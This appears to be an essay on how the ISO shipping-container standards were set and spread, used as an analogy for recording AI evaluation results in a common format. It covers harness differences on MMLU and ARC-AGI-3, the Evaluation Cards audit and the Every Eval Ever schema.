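| 1AA | 40 ft | 8 ft 6 in |
| 1B | 30 ft | 8 ft |
| 1C | 20 ft | 8 ft |
| 1D | 10 ft | 8 ft |
| 1E | 6 ft 8 in | 8 ft |
| 1F | 5 ft | 8 ft |

The main change in the second edition was the addition of the 1AA, a container 8 feet 6 inches high. Carriers on the North Atlantic were already using containers of that height, and in 1969 the American delegation asked TC 104 to include them. A majority of the committee's participating members approved the revision, which went directly to the Council under a shortened procedure. The second edition came out only 32 months after the first.

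The table also shows that ISO had not chosen a single size. The document listed lengths besides the 20 and 40 feet that Levinson, in his museum essay, says ISO settled on, though most containers did end up at those two lengths. TC 104 later dropped the 5-foot and 6-foot-8-inch boxes because they proved too small for transatlantic traffic and coupling them together did not win support at ISO.

ISO also issued R 790 (1968), which covered the marking of Series 1 containers. ISO later combined it with a separate document on identification codes, according to the introduction to ISO's *Freight containers* (1984).

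The corner fitting standard took the longest to publish, even though TC 104 had agreed on the design in 1965. ISO circulated a draft in March 1968, and it received enough votes to pass. But the committee had made technical changes in the meantime, so it sent out a second draft in January 1969. ISO published the final version as R 1161 in January 1970.

MarineLink (1969) reported that the American standard was ambiguous about how hard a ship's crew could pull on a fitting when lashing a container to the deck, while the ISO draft set limits of 30 long tons vertically and 15 horizontally. The 1979 edition of ISO's *Series 1 freight containers* kept the horizontal limit as 150 kilonewtons, which is almost exactly 15 long tons.

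R 1161 specifies the position, size and shape of the holes in the fitting, and the thickness of the walls that have holes in them, because the locks have to engage there. The other walls can be any thickness as long as they do not intrude on the space inside, and owners may add other ways of lifting the container. ISO describes this as limiting the text to "those details vital to this function", meaning the exchange of containers between modes of transport. A format for AI reports would need similar limits, though it is much harder to say which details of an evaluation are vital to comparing it with another.

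Twenty-seven member bodies approved the second draft. France and Britain opposed it, although the design had passed unanimously at The Hague and Britain had voted for R 668. Australia, Poland and the Soviet Union, which had opposed R 668, voted for R 1161. No member body opposed the 1979 edition, which France and Britain supported.

Some lists of the first container standards date R 668 to January 1968, but its cover is dated February, the month the Council accepted it. The same lists often include R 1897, on minimum internal dimensions, but that number belongs to ISO's *Phenol, o-Cresol, m-Cresol, p-Cresol, Cresylic Acid and Xylenols for Industrial Use* (1971), which explains how to measure the water in phenol. The number is probably a mistake for 1894, the number of ISO's *General purpose series 1 freight containers* (1979). That standard requires a container to be at least 2.33 metres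 wide inside, which leaves about 11 centimetres for the two side walls together.

### Outside limits, neutral sizes and the Navy

Vincent Grey, who chaired TC 104, wrote in 1992 that the committee's standard differed from both Sea-Land's and Matson's containers in sizes, corner fittings, weight ratings, test methods and markings. He denied that this was "a wilful effort to isolate the two pioneering companies". He thought the standard container had to survive in more places than either company's did. As chairman he had an interest in saying so, but the record supports him on length. MH-5 had decided against both companies' lengths before TC 104 existed, and the road limits of 1959 largely explain why.

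The choice spared newcomers from buying a competitor's design and gave neither pioneer an advantage. The sizes were less neutral between countries, because they came from an American committee and fitted American road law. The Europeans who objected had to give way.

Rivals probably agreed on container sizes mainly because road laws had already eliminated many of the alternatives. The engineers on MH-5 could not change a state's trailer limit, and TC 104 had to work with the road rules of its members. Delegates could therefore give up a size they preferred without conceding that a competitor's was better. AI evaluations have few limits of this kind. No law or physical constraint sets the number of trials for a task, so each developer can keep defending the number that suits it. Training computation is a partial exception, because a legal threshold such as California's 10^26 operations gives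 every developer near it a reason to want one method of counting.

The Navy's part is harder to judge because the evidence comes only from Levinson. According to him, the Navy "didn't care about the details" as long as all containers were the same size and would be useful in a war. Unusually among the participants, it had a strong interest in agreement and no design of its own to defend. A government department that buys AI services could likewise need comparable reports without minding much whose layout they follow.

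But the American government did not insist on the committee's sizes. The change to the Merchant Marine Act removed any preference for them, and in 1967 Sea-Land, which had opposed the standard sizes, won a Defense Department contract to supply troops in Vietnam by container ship. By 1965 the military also had about 100,000 containers, most of them steel boxes 8 feet 6 inches long, which matched none of the standard lengths.

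## How did the ISO sizes spread, and whom did they not suit?

ISO adopted neither Sea-Land's 35-foot box nor Matson's 24-foot one, though the two companies dominated American container traffic in 1965. By 1990 the world's dry-cargo containers were equivalent to about 5.1 million 20-foot boxes. Only 1.6% of that fleet did not match ISO heights and lengths, according to a study Egyedi cites. No government had ordered carriers to change. Sea-Land held out for more than a decade, and the standard spread mainly through companies that had no old containers to protect.

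### A neutral Congress

The amendment that grew out of Sea-Land and Matson's lobbying became law on 16 March 1968, a month after ISO published R 668. *Public Law 90-268* (1968) barred the government from preferring one carrier to another because of the length, height or width of its containers or the shipboard cells that hold them. Federal agencies that paid to move government property in containers they did not own could no longer ask for a particular size, unless the Secretary of Defense decided that the military needed one. The ban on preferences is still in the US Code, at *46 U.S.C. § 50108* (2006).

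The act treated all sizes alike, so an official could not insist on 35-foot boxes either. In practice this helped the companies with unusual boxes, because the government could no longer make the standard a condition of its business, as it had before. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, report that in 1961 the Federal Maritime Board set the same dimensions as the MH-5 committee and announced that only ships designed for those sizes could receive federal construction subsidies.

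### Sea-Land's 35-foot ships

The Vietnam War made the Defense Department one of Sea-Land's main customers. Before then, according to Levinson (2006), the department had never shipped freight with the company, even to Alaska or Puerto Rico, which Sea-Land already served, because the armed forces had no equipment for 35-foot containers. The military had also divided the freight on each route among all the US-flag lines that served it. It introduced competitive bidding in 1966 and 1967, and Sea-Land earned $450 million from the department between 1967 and 1973. For comparison, the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds paid $530 million for all of Sea-Land in 1969, according to Invention and Technology.

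Bernhofen and colleagues note that by 1970 half of the military cargo on critical routes to Vietnam travelled in containers. At first the ships returned with empty containers, and Levinson has argued that this spare capacity helped containers spread in East Asia. The war was therefore good for containers in general, but it is much weaker evidence for the ISO sizes, because it gave the largest company outside the standard several years of income from its own boxes.

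MarineLink explains that a 35-foot container could, with some adjustment, travel in a slot built for a 40-foot one, but a 40-foot container could not fit in a 35-foot slot. This left Sea-Land's ships unable to carry other lines' 40-foot containers, although those lines could carry Sea-Land's if they accepted some empty space. The company's SL-7s, a class of large, fast ships, could not be reconfigured for 40-foot containers and became less attractive as those containers spread. Sea-Land still ran them until the early 1980s, in the end mainly for refrigerated cargo, a business it continued to dominate with 35-foot containers. It then sold the ships to the US government.

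The conversion had no single date. Invention and Technology reports that Sea-Land had to convert some of its cellular ships (ships with vertical guides for containers) but gives neither the dates nor the cost. Egyedi's bibliography lists a May 1978 article headlined "Brazil aims to ban 35 ft containers", so 35-foot containers were apparently still reaching foreign ports ten years after R 668.

Matson's conversion is harder to trace, because Egyedi records the company's opposition to the standard but not when it gave up 24-foot boxes. Matson may have had less reason to hurry, since its main route ran between California and Hawaii and it could control the equipment at both ends. Neither history gives the cost of either company's conversion, so the SL-7s are the clearest evidence that staying outside the standard was expensive.

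### Companies without old boxes

Egyedi considers competition from Sea-Land an important reason that European shipping lines started using containers. Most of these lines belonged to conferences, groups of lines that agreed on rates and shares of traffic for a particular route. Sea-Land began sailing the North Atlantic in 1966 and charged 12% less than the conferences did.

Shipping lines had to spend heavily on container ships that might not make a profit, and they might all build too many at once. To share the cost, British lines founded two consortia, Overseas Containers Ltd in 1965 and Associated Container Transportation in 1966. Five European lines, including Cunard and Holland America, formed the Atlantic Container Line. In the Netherlands, a series of mergers began in 1963 and had a similar purpose by 1970. The last merger, that year, created a company big enough to pay for container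 ships and keep them busy.

Companies that share a ship need containers that fit the same slots. These lines were also new to the business and had few containers to write off, so the ISO sizes cost them little more than any others would have. The ships that the Atlantic Container Line built in 1967 took 20- and 40-foot containers, as well as trucks and loose pallets, because the owners were not yet sure which method would win. ISO did not publish R 668 until the following year, so the line must have relied on the draft or on the American standard of 1965. Sea-Land opposed the ISO sizes, but the competitors that its low rates had pushed into the container business bought them.

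In his essay for the Australian National Maritime Museum, Levinson says that agreement on sizes allowed lines to invest in ships that carried only containers on long routes. The Geography of Transport Systems' *The Dawn of Containerization* likewise credits the standard with making single-purpose ships and specialised terminals possible. The first container ships were converted cargo vessels that held about 500 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units; a 40-foot box counts as two). Their purpose-built successors held about 1,500, and a third generation, which entered service from 1972, held about 3,000. A single company would have had difficulty filling a ship that size from its own customers.

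At first, New York and London did not want to spend much on an unproven technology, so many container lines had to use smaller ports and install their own cranes. The first crane built for containers started work in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the output of a gang of dockers. Once the savings were clear, ports competed for container lines, and some old ones lost badly. Newark and Oakland took business from New York and San Francisco, and Tilbury and Felixstowe took it from London and Liverpool. A port that had paid for a crane wanted boxes from as many lines as possible, so it had a reason to prefer a common size.

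Leasing firms had a similar reason. A company that rents out containers needs a box that any carrier will accept, and a 35-foot box would have had few customers besides Sea-Land. Bernhofen and colleagues say that leasing companies grew after ISO set the standard, and that renting made it much cheaper to start using containers. Smith (1978), in *What We Learned from the First Container Revolution*, calls the leasing company's role "critical", partly because it managed and maintained the fleet. Neither work says what share of containers was leased, so it is hard to tell how much of the standard's spread was due to leasing. (Smith was looking for lessons for air freight, where the ISO box itself has hardly mattered because its weight and volume do not suit aircraft.)

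Customs treaties also made it easier to move containers between countries. Under a convention concluded in Geneva in May 1956, participating countries let foreign containers in for three months without charging duty or tax. Forty-four states ratified it. A revised version, which the BIC helped to bring about, took effect in 1975. The first convention predated all the ISO sizes, so it did not favour them.

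On land, eleven European railway companies formed Intercontainer in 1967 to carry containers across borders, and eight more joined later. A 1967 study of British costs found that rail was cheaper than road for journeys of more than 100 miles.

The road hauliers of Rotterdam did less well, though they carried more than half of the port's containers in 1967. Moving a container took less skill and equipment than moving loose cargo, so newcomers entered the trade and rates fell. The shipping lines owned the containers and bargained harder than the hauliers' old customers had. About 70 Dutch hauliers tried to act together in 1966 but could not agree on rates, and the group broke up in 1974. A second attempt in 1981 also failed.

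The hauliers had adopted the standard, and it made them easy to replace. An AI developer might worry about the same thing, since customers can switch between models more easily when the models are easy to compare.

### How far the standard spread

Traffic at Rotterdam, the largest port in Europe, grew more than sevenfold from 150,000 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units) in 1968 to 1,107,000 in 1974. Ports had only begun to report their traffic in TEU around 1970. The 20-foot box had become a unit of measurement, and a 35-foot box counted as 1.75 TEU.

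Bernhofen and colleagues measured how quickly Britain and Japan switched to containers by calculating how much of the cargo that could go in containers actually did. In Britain the share rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. In Japan it rose from 20% in 1970 to about 50% in 1973 and more than 80% by the late 1970s. Of the 157 countries in their data, 122 began handling containers at a port or rail terminal between 1966 and 1983, and the other 35 still had no such terminal in 1990.

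These figures count containers of every size. The best evidence for the ISO sizes is that 1.6% of the 1990 fleet, about 82,000 TEU, departed from them. At the end of the 1960s Sea-Land had 27,000 containers. If all of them were 35 feet long, they came to about 47,000 TEU, less than 1% of the 1990 fleet. The ISO sizes would therefore still have dominated if Sea-Land had kept all of those containers. Growth elsewhere probably did more than conversion to make the pioneers' sizes rare.

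The 1.6% covers only height and length. About 95% of the world's containers were 8 feet wide in 1993, so owners seem to have departed from the standard more often on width, which the Europeans had fought over in 1963.

### Did the standard increase trade?

The study by Bernhofen and colleagues tries to measure the effect of containers on trade between 1962 and 1990. It treats a pair of countries as containerised from the year in which both have used a container port or rail terminal. It then compares the growth of trade in some 500 categories of goods, mostly over five-year periods. In simplified form, the equation is:

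Δ ln(trade) = β₁ × Δcont + β₂ × (Δcont × prod) + controls

Here "cont" changes from 0 to 1 when the pair becomes containerised, and "prod" is 1 for goods that a 1968 German engineering study judged suitable for containers. β₁ measures how much faster trade grew between containerised pairs than between other pairs, and β₂ measures how much faster still it grew for the suitable goods. The controls account for trade agreements and for anything that affected all of a country's trade, or all trade in a product, in the same period.

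For 22 industrialised countries, trade 15 years after adopting containers was an estimated 13.4 times what it would otherwise have been, an increase of 1,240%. This figure comes from adding the estimates of β₁, which are 0.987 for the period of adoption and 0.842 and 0.766 for the next two periods, and taking the exponential of the sum (e^2.595 ≈ 13.4). By the same method, a free-trade agreement raised trade by 68%.

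The 1,240% almost certainly includes much besides the effect of containers. Countries chose when to build container terminals, and they may have built them because trade was already growing. Bernhofen and colleagues tested for this by looking at trade growth before adoption. The 22 countries passed the main version of the test but failed some others, while the full set of 157 failed consistently. Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution about treating the result as an effect of containers.

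The comparison between goods is more credible. Some unmeasured event might have increased trade between two countries just as they adopted containers, but it is harder to think of one that would have favoured only the goods that fit in containers. The estimated effect was 17.4%, all within the first five years. This estimate still depends on how the goods are classified. It rose to 85% over ten years when Bernhofen and colleagues used American shipping records from 2003 to remove doubtful products from the comparison group.

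Neither comparison can separate the effect of the standard from that of the container itself. A terminal built for Sea-Land's 35-foot boxes would count as adoption just as one built for ISO boxes would. ISO also issued its standard to every country at once. International adoption in the data begins in 1966, when TC 104 had already agreed on its draft sizes and corner fitting, so there is no group of countries that took up containers without the standard. To isolate the standard's effect, a researcher would need to compare routes where lines shared a common box with similar routes where each line kept its own.

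Case studies have the same problem, but some of their details are suggestive. The consulting firm McKinsey found that a British or European docker handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons in 1970–71. Any box a crane could lift would have brought much of that gain. Over the same period, the number of European ports where ships loaded for Australia fell from 11 to three. That looks more like an effect of standardization, because railways had to bring boxes from a wide area to the port each ship used.

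### Pallets and swap bodies

Egyedi argues that a gateway has to be compatible in three ways. It must fit the equipment (technical), suit the way carriers and their customers do business (operational), and comply with national rules and transport policies (political). If a standard lacks any of these, competing gateways will develop. The ISO container did well on all three on the ocean routes between industrial countries, but worse within Europe, where most freight did not travel by ocean.

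The main operational problem was the wooden pallet. In the 1960s many people saw pallets as an alternative to containers. The Norwegian company Olsen Lines preferred pallets because factories already used them, so goods could go from production line to customer without repacking. Norwegian studies also found that ships designed for pallets were cheaper to run.

Container operators did not want to give up space to pallets. In 1963 the Scandinavian countries asked TC 104 to adapt the container to a pallet of 800 by 1,200 millimetres, without success. In the early 1970s carriers realised that they could save more by handling cargo cheaply than by filling all the space in a container. Pallets then began to make sense, but the container's width was already fixed.

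Both of the common European pallets are 1.2 metres long, so two of them end to end across a container need 2.40 metres, plus some room for cargo that hangs over the edge. The ISO container was too narrow:

| Container | Outside width (m) | Inside width (m) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO Series 1 | 2.438 | at least 2.33 |
| European swap body, 1992 standard | 2.50 | 2.44 |
| Preferred by most European delegates to TC 104 in the 1980s | 2.55 | 2.46 |

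German operators developed the swap body, a container for road and rail, in the late 1960s. It used the full width that European roads allowed, and it had four folding legs so that a driver could leave it standing at a factory without a crane, much as the Reichsbahn had wanted to do with its wheeled containers in 1933. Its walls took up only about 6 centimetres of the width, while those of an ISO container can take up 11. The thin walls made it light and roomy, but operators could not stack it, so it was unsuitable for a container ship's hold.

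Swap bodies spread to Sweden, Norway and France in the 1970s. A 1983 agreement between the transport company Intercontainer and the UIRR, an association of companies that sent trucks by rail, helped them spread further. It divided the market by giving ISO containers to Intercontainer and trailers to the UIRR, but both could carry swap bodies. By 1990 Germany alone had about 50,000 swap bodies of the most common type. The European Commission decided in 1992 that the agreement restricted competition, and it was dissolved. In the same year the European standards committee, CEN, completed a standard for swap-body dimensions.

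European carriers rejected ISO's container width but accepted its lifting method. Later swap bodies had eight corner fittings, so operators could stack them and lift them with ISO equipment. Similarly, AI developers who refuse to run a common set of tests might still agree to record their results in the same fields.

### Developing countries and the United Nations

TC 104 also considered a third series of small containers, mainly as a political gesture to the Soviet Union, where many were in use. According to a committee document of December 1975, the committee excluded them because they suited traffic within a continent, needed different handling equipment and would have added more sizes. It also feared that developing countries would build facilities for Series 3, neglect Series 1 and so hold back their own growth.

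Developing countries also complained about TC 104. In 1974 the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) set up a group of governments to study container standards. The group's report criticised ISO for repeatedly discussing larger containers, which developing countries feared would make their earlier investments obsolete. They said TC 104 ignored their ports' problems and the kinds of goods they exported. TC 104 held all its meetings in industrial countries, and the experts who drafted the standards came from those countries too.

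The countries that had so many objections to ISO proposed, as a remedy, to make its standards compulsory by writing them into an international convention on transport. They had already paid for equipment that fitted the existing sizes, and a treaty would have made those sizes harder to change. ISO's defenders replied that standards are seldom suitable everywhere, have to keep up with technology and should win acceptance on their technical merits, with each country adopting them at its own pace.

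There is some evidence that poorer countries gained less, or at least later. In the comparison between goods, the effect on trade among all 157 countries was about 14%, and none of it appeared in the first five years. Bernhofen and colleagues suggest that poorer countries lacked the factories or the inland transport to take full advantage of containers. They also found photographs of containers travelling on modified rowing boats in the Comoros, which had no container terminal.

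### Taller boxes, but not longer ones

TC 104 found it much easier to change the height of its containers than the length or width. In 1972 it extended the 8-foot-6-inch height from the 40-foot box to the 20- and 30-foot ones. ISO later added a 9-foot-6-inch height. A taller box has the same floor and spacing between its corner fittings, so existing cranes can still lift it, although some roads and bridges may lack the headroom.

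The pressure for bigger containers came from the United States. In the early 1980s a federal law replaced state limits on trucks and allowed containers 45 feet long (later 48), 8 feet 6 inches wide and 9 feet 6 inches high. TC 104 set up a working group in 1982, and its chairman, Vincent Grey, proposed the extra 6 inches of width. He also suggested replacing the single container with several types, each only as strong as its own form of transport required, because road and rail users were paying to move heavy walls that only ships needed.

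Shipping lines objected to the cost. European and developing countries cited their road laws, and Switzerland, which had reluctantly raised its limit from 2.50 to 2.55 metres, refused to raise it further. The committee dissolved the group in 1985 without changing the sizes.

The Americans raised the subject again in 1987, and this time the working group started with the pallet and sized the container around it. It soon agreed on a width of 8 feet 6 inches and a height of 9 feet 6 inches. Length was again the hardest part. An American advisory group wanted a box about 48 feet 6 inches long, but the committee chose a French proposal for 49 feet, with a half-length version of 24 feet 5 inches. The 1991 draft gave the long box four extra fittings on top, in the same positions as those of a 40-foot container, so existing equipment could grip it.

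Before putting the draft to a vote, TC 104 waited for a worldwide survey of its likely consequences. The survey, published in 1994, found problems of all three of Egyedi's kinds:

- **Technical:** Most container ships could not hold the new box, and the legs of many port cranes were too close together to let it through. On a 60-foot European railway wagon, it would have left 11 feet empty.
- **Operational:** The expected profits were marginal, and terminals would have needed more space to store another size.
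- **Political:** The box was too big for the road rules of many countries.

Egyedi notes that the committee had treated road rules as changeable and compatibility with the corner fittings as essential. In the early 1960s it had taken the road rules as given, and the survey suggested that it should have done so again. By then, millions of Series 1 containers were also in use, and owners had bought ships, cranes and wagons to carry them. The United Nations and the European Commission opposed larger containers on the basis of the survey, and TC 104 accepted the result. The half-length box had a better reception, because it was wide enough for pallets and current equipment could handle it.

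## Why are AI evaluation results hard to compare, and what would a common format record?

Two AI test scores look comparable even if they come from different questions, settings or scoring rules. European carriers discovered that the ISO container was too narrow when they tried to load two pallets side by side, but a reader can subtract one percentage from another without discovering that the tests differed.

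### One model, two scores

LLaMA 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different harnesses. Whether a model that scored 55 ranks above LLaMA 65B therefore depends on which of the two scores is used.

Evaluation harnesses can differ in how they score answers. On a multiple-choice question, the open-source lm-eval-harness takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Stanford's HELM usually checks whether the model's written answer matches the correct one. The same model can score well with one method and badly with the other.

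The name of a metric can also hide a difference. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

Here L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the text's length. Some programs measure length in words and others in tokens, the pieces a model breaks words into. On one standard text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, while OPT-6.7B has 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is about half of OPT's per token but 72% of OPT's per word, because the two models break words into different numbers of tokens. Both calculations are correct, and many papers call either result "perplexity".

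### Two ways to play the same games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The *Results* page of ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. A reader cannot tell from that score how much the harness contributed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller account of the previous version, released in September. It lists 12 results for one model:

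| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% with the same parameters. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense conversations that grow too long.

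OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. In July the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's table for the next model shows a gap in the same direction.

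According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in its official scores to keep comparisons fair. The article also raises the question of whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked some useful features. If so, the common set-up may have suited some companies' models better than others.

Both tests are worth running. A researcher comparing models will prefer to use the same interface for each, while a customer wants to know what the product can do with its usual features. ARC Prize now treats these as separate questions in its testing policy and promises to label the harness for each result.

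AI evaluation scores are hard to compare when they are reported without the test setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence "on the strength of a 99.9% score". ARC Prize's list of results has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in under two months. But the July figure comes from the official harness and the September one from the adapter. On the official harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, 55 points above GPT-5.6. That is still remarkable progress, but the other 37 points came with the change of harness.

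Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several. Its policy also caps each run at $10,000, but these 12 results cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so a general policy is a poor substitute for a record of what happened in each run.

### A tie that depended on the answer format

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model finds problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model gave o3 and the earlier o1 the same score of 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44%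 and o1 35%.

The tie made o3 look no better than o1 at a skill that could help someone misuse a virus. Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier format may have been too close to the ceiling to show the improvement. OpenAI had also used an early version of the question set, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI named its format, but its report could not have warned readers that the format departed from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio had not yet published that method. A later reader would need a record of both the format and the test version to see why the two results disagree.

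### What 102,000 results leave out

The June 2026 audit in *Evaluation Cards* measured how often public results come with enough information to explain such gaps. It covered about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from harness logs, public leaderboards and direct contributions. Software matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric.

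That produced 50,461 combinations, of which 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, the audit checked only two such fields, the maximum output length (missing from 95.6% of all combinations) and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is (missing from 93.9%). For agents, it also checked for the harness, the plan of steps in the evaluation and the limits on the run. No agentic result included the plan or the limits.

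The audit was lenient in some ways, because it did not check for hardware or random seeds. But a setting missing from a database may still be in the original publication. If somebody copies a score from a leaderboard, for example, the temperature may be in the appendix of a paper that the leaderboard does not mention. *Evaluation Cards* describes the gaps as properties of the public record, which seems fair if it means that readers will not find the settings next to the score. The gaps are weaker evidence that developers never disclosed the settings.

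For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers filled in none.

Such overlap is rare. Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so roughly 900 had results from more than one. How often did the parties disagree? The audit gives two very different figures:

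- Among all pairs with more than one party, **7.2%** showed a difference above the audit's 5% threshold.
- Among the 181 groups in which several organisations had results for the same metric, 94 exceeded the threshold, or **51.9%**.

This is probably because most of the 900 pairs have no metric in common, so their results cannot conflict. If so, the second figure is a better guide to what happens when two organisations measure the same thing, but it comes from a tiny, non-random part of the database. The threshold also does not account for chance. A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so some of the 94 differences may be noise.

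Without good records, the only way to settle a disagreement is to run the test again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost up to $368,000 if each had 1,000 short questions. The 12 results for GPT-6 Astra cost $358,503 in total. Tests of agents are making reruns far more expensive, which makes good records more valuable.

### A schema for results

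Every Eval Ever, the shared schema and database, stores each result with the information needed to interpret it, but does not run tests. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 formats.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design and about 110 more gave informal comments. A field had to appear already in at least one framework or publication, and most contributors had to consider it necessary for understanding or reusing a score. They also had to expect that other evaluators would be able to report it. The schema has five blocks:

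| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, how the database obtained it, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer |
| Model | The model's name and developer, and the service or software through which the evaluator ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit, stopping rules and other choices about how the model generates text |
| Results | The metric, its range, whether lower is better, the score and its uncertainty |
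| Individual answers | Prompts, outputs, correct answers, scores and any use of tools |

A common format would record whether higher or lower scores are better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests. The format would also record which service hosted the model, because the same parameters can give different results when different companies host them.

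Each record must identify its source, the evaluation software and the model, and include at least one result. Each result needs the name and data source of the test, a description of the metric, and a score. The settings, the individual answers and the date of the test are optional. Batzner and colleagues wanted to accept incomplete records because a stricter schema would have excluded most existing results.

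This choice means that a valid record can leave out the reason for a score. The LLaMA case would be easy to explain, since the two records would name different evaluation software. But the memory features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would be optional settings, so a record could report the 99.9% score without them and still pass every check.

Contributors to the database often leave the optional fields empty. Averaged over the 31 formats, the temperature and the output limit each appear in 23% of records. The service that ran the model appears in 27% on the same average, but in under 2% of all results, because the largest sources omit it.

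Batzner and colleagues consider reformatting logs by hand a major barrier to adoption, so they wrote converters for three common harnesses. The converters have to interpret the logs as well as copy them. For instance, HELM spreads its information over several files, and lm-eval-harness sometimes puts the model's details into one string that the converter has to split up. If an individual answer from lm-eval-harness has no numerical score, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong, so missing data can look like a failure by the model.

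When somebody submits a record, software checks that the required fields are present, that each entry has the right type and that the parts are consistent with each other. It can also warn of missing files and duplicates, but none of these checks test whether the score is correct.

Contributors cannot change a record once the database has accepted it, though they can attach a correction or retract it. The database keeps conflicting results, so both LLaMA scores are valid entries. It gives each run a separate identifier because any fixed list of settings might miss something that distinguishes two runs. Users have to decide which entries are duplicates.

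The individual answers are probably the most useful optional part. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones, answer by answer. On one benchmark, the two runs used identical instructions but had no questions in common, because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, the official record contained empty answers from the Pythia model, each scored zero, while the new run had real answers and slightly higher scores. Neither problem would have been visible in the averages. Some differences still could not be explained, because the records lacked some details of how the model had run.

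### What a harness already knows

Much of the missing information exists at the time of the test. Inspect AI, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log for each evaluation. According to Batzner and colleagues' description, the log has these main parts:

- **eval** holds the task, dataset, model, software versions and generation settings.
- **plan** lists the steps that the harness takes to get an answer from the model.
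- **results** contains the overall scores, and **stats** the times and summary counts.
- **samples** has the full trace of each question, and **reductions** the combined score when a question has several scores.

The converter can extract from this log the tools available to an agent, the limits on its run and the configuration of the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent works. The plan and the limits were the two fields missing from every agentic result in the audit. An evaluator who uses Inspect already has both, so reporting them would take little extra work.

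The log can also identify the model more precisely than the name the evaluator requested. For example, an evaluator may have requested "gpt-4o-mini", while the model's output identifies the version dated 18 July 2024. Developers often replace the model behind a general name, so reports should give the dated version.

Publishing the whole log would reveal too much for most purposes, because it can contain test questions that a developer could then use to train its next model. A common format could instead include the log's settings and scores and leave the full traces with the evaluator or an auditor.

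### Two invented records

Suppose a developer and an auditor test the same model, Larch-2, on the same 200 algebra questions. The model and the figures are invented, and the fields are a simplified selection from Every Eval Ever.

| Field | Developer's record | Auditor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | First party | Third party |
| Evaluation software | Inspect AI | Inspect AI |
| Model version | Larch-2, 1 March | Larch-2, 1 March |
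| Metric | Accuracy, higher is better | Accuracy, higher is better |
| Score | 71% (142 of 200) | 58% (116 of 200) |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Maximum output | 32,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Answers cut off by the limit | 0 | 34 |

The auditor's score was 13 points lower than the developer's, a difference too large to put down to chance. It was lower because the auditor set a smaller maximum output, which stopped the model before it had finished 34 of its answers, and the harness marked those wrong. A reader who saw only the scores might suspect the developer of exaggerating.

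The individual answers can confirm this. If the model got 27 of those 34 questions right in the developer's run, the developer counted 115 correct answers on the other 166 questions and the auditor counted 116. The model performed almost identically when it had room to finish. If the temperature had also differed, the records would only have narrowed down the possible causes, and someone would have had to rerun the test.

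The field needed to settle this is optional in Every Eval Ever, and it is missing from 95.6% of the combinations in the audit. A stricter format could require it for new results and still accept old results without it.

### From a benchmark's name to a particular score

Even a complete record can mislead if "MATH" means one set of questions to the evaluator and another to the reader. Evaluation Cards, the format behind the audit, therefore replaces the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels. The *Evaluation Cards* paper gives the example of a claim that the model GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, which has the following path:

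1. **Family:** MATH, a group of related tests
2. **Composite:** Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks
3. **Benchmark:** MATH-500
4. **Split:** advanced mathematics
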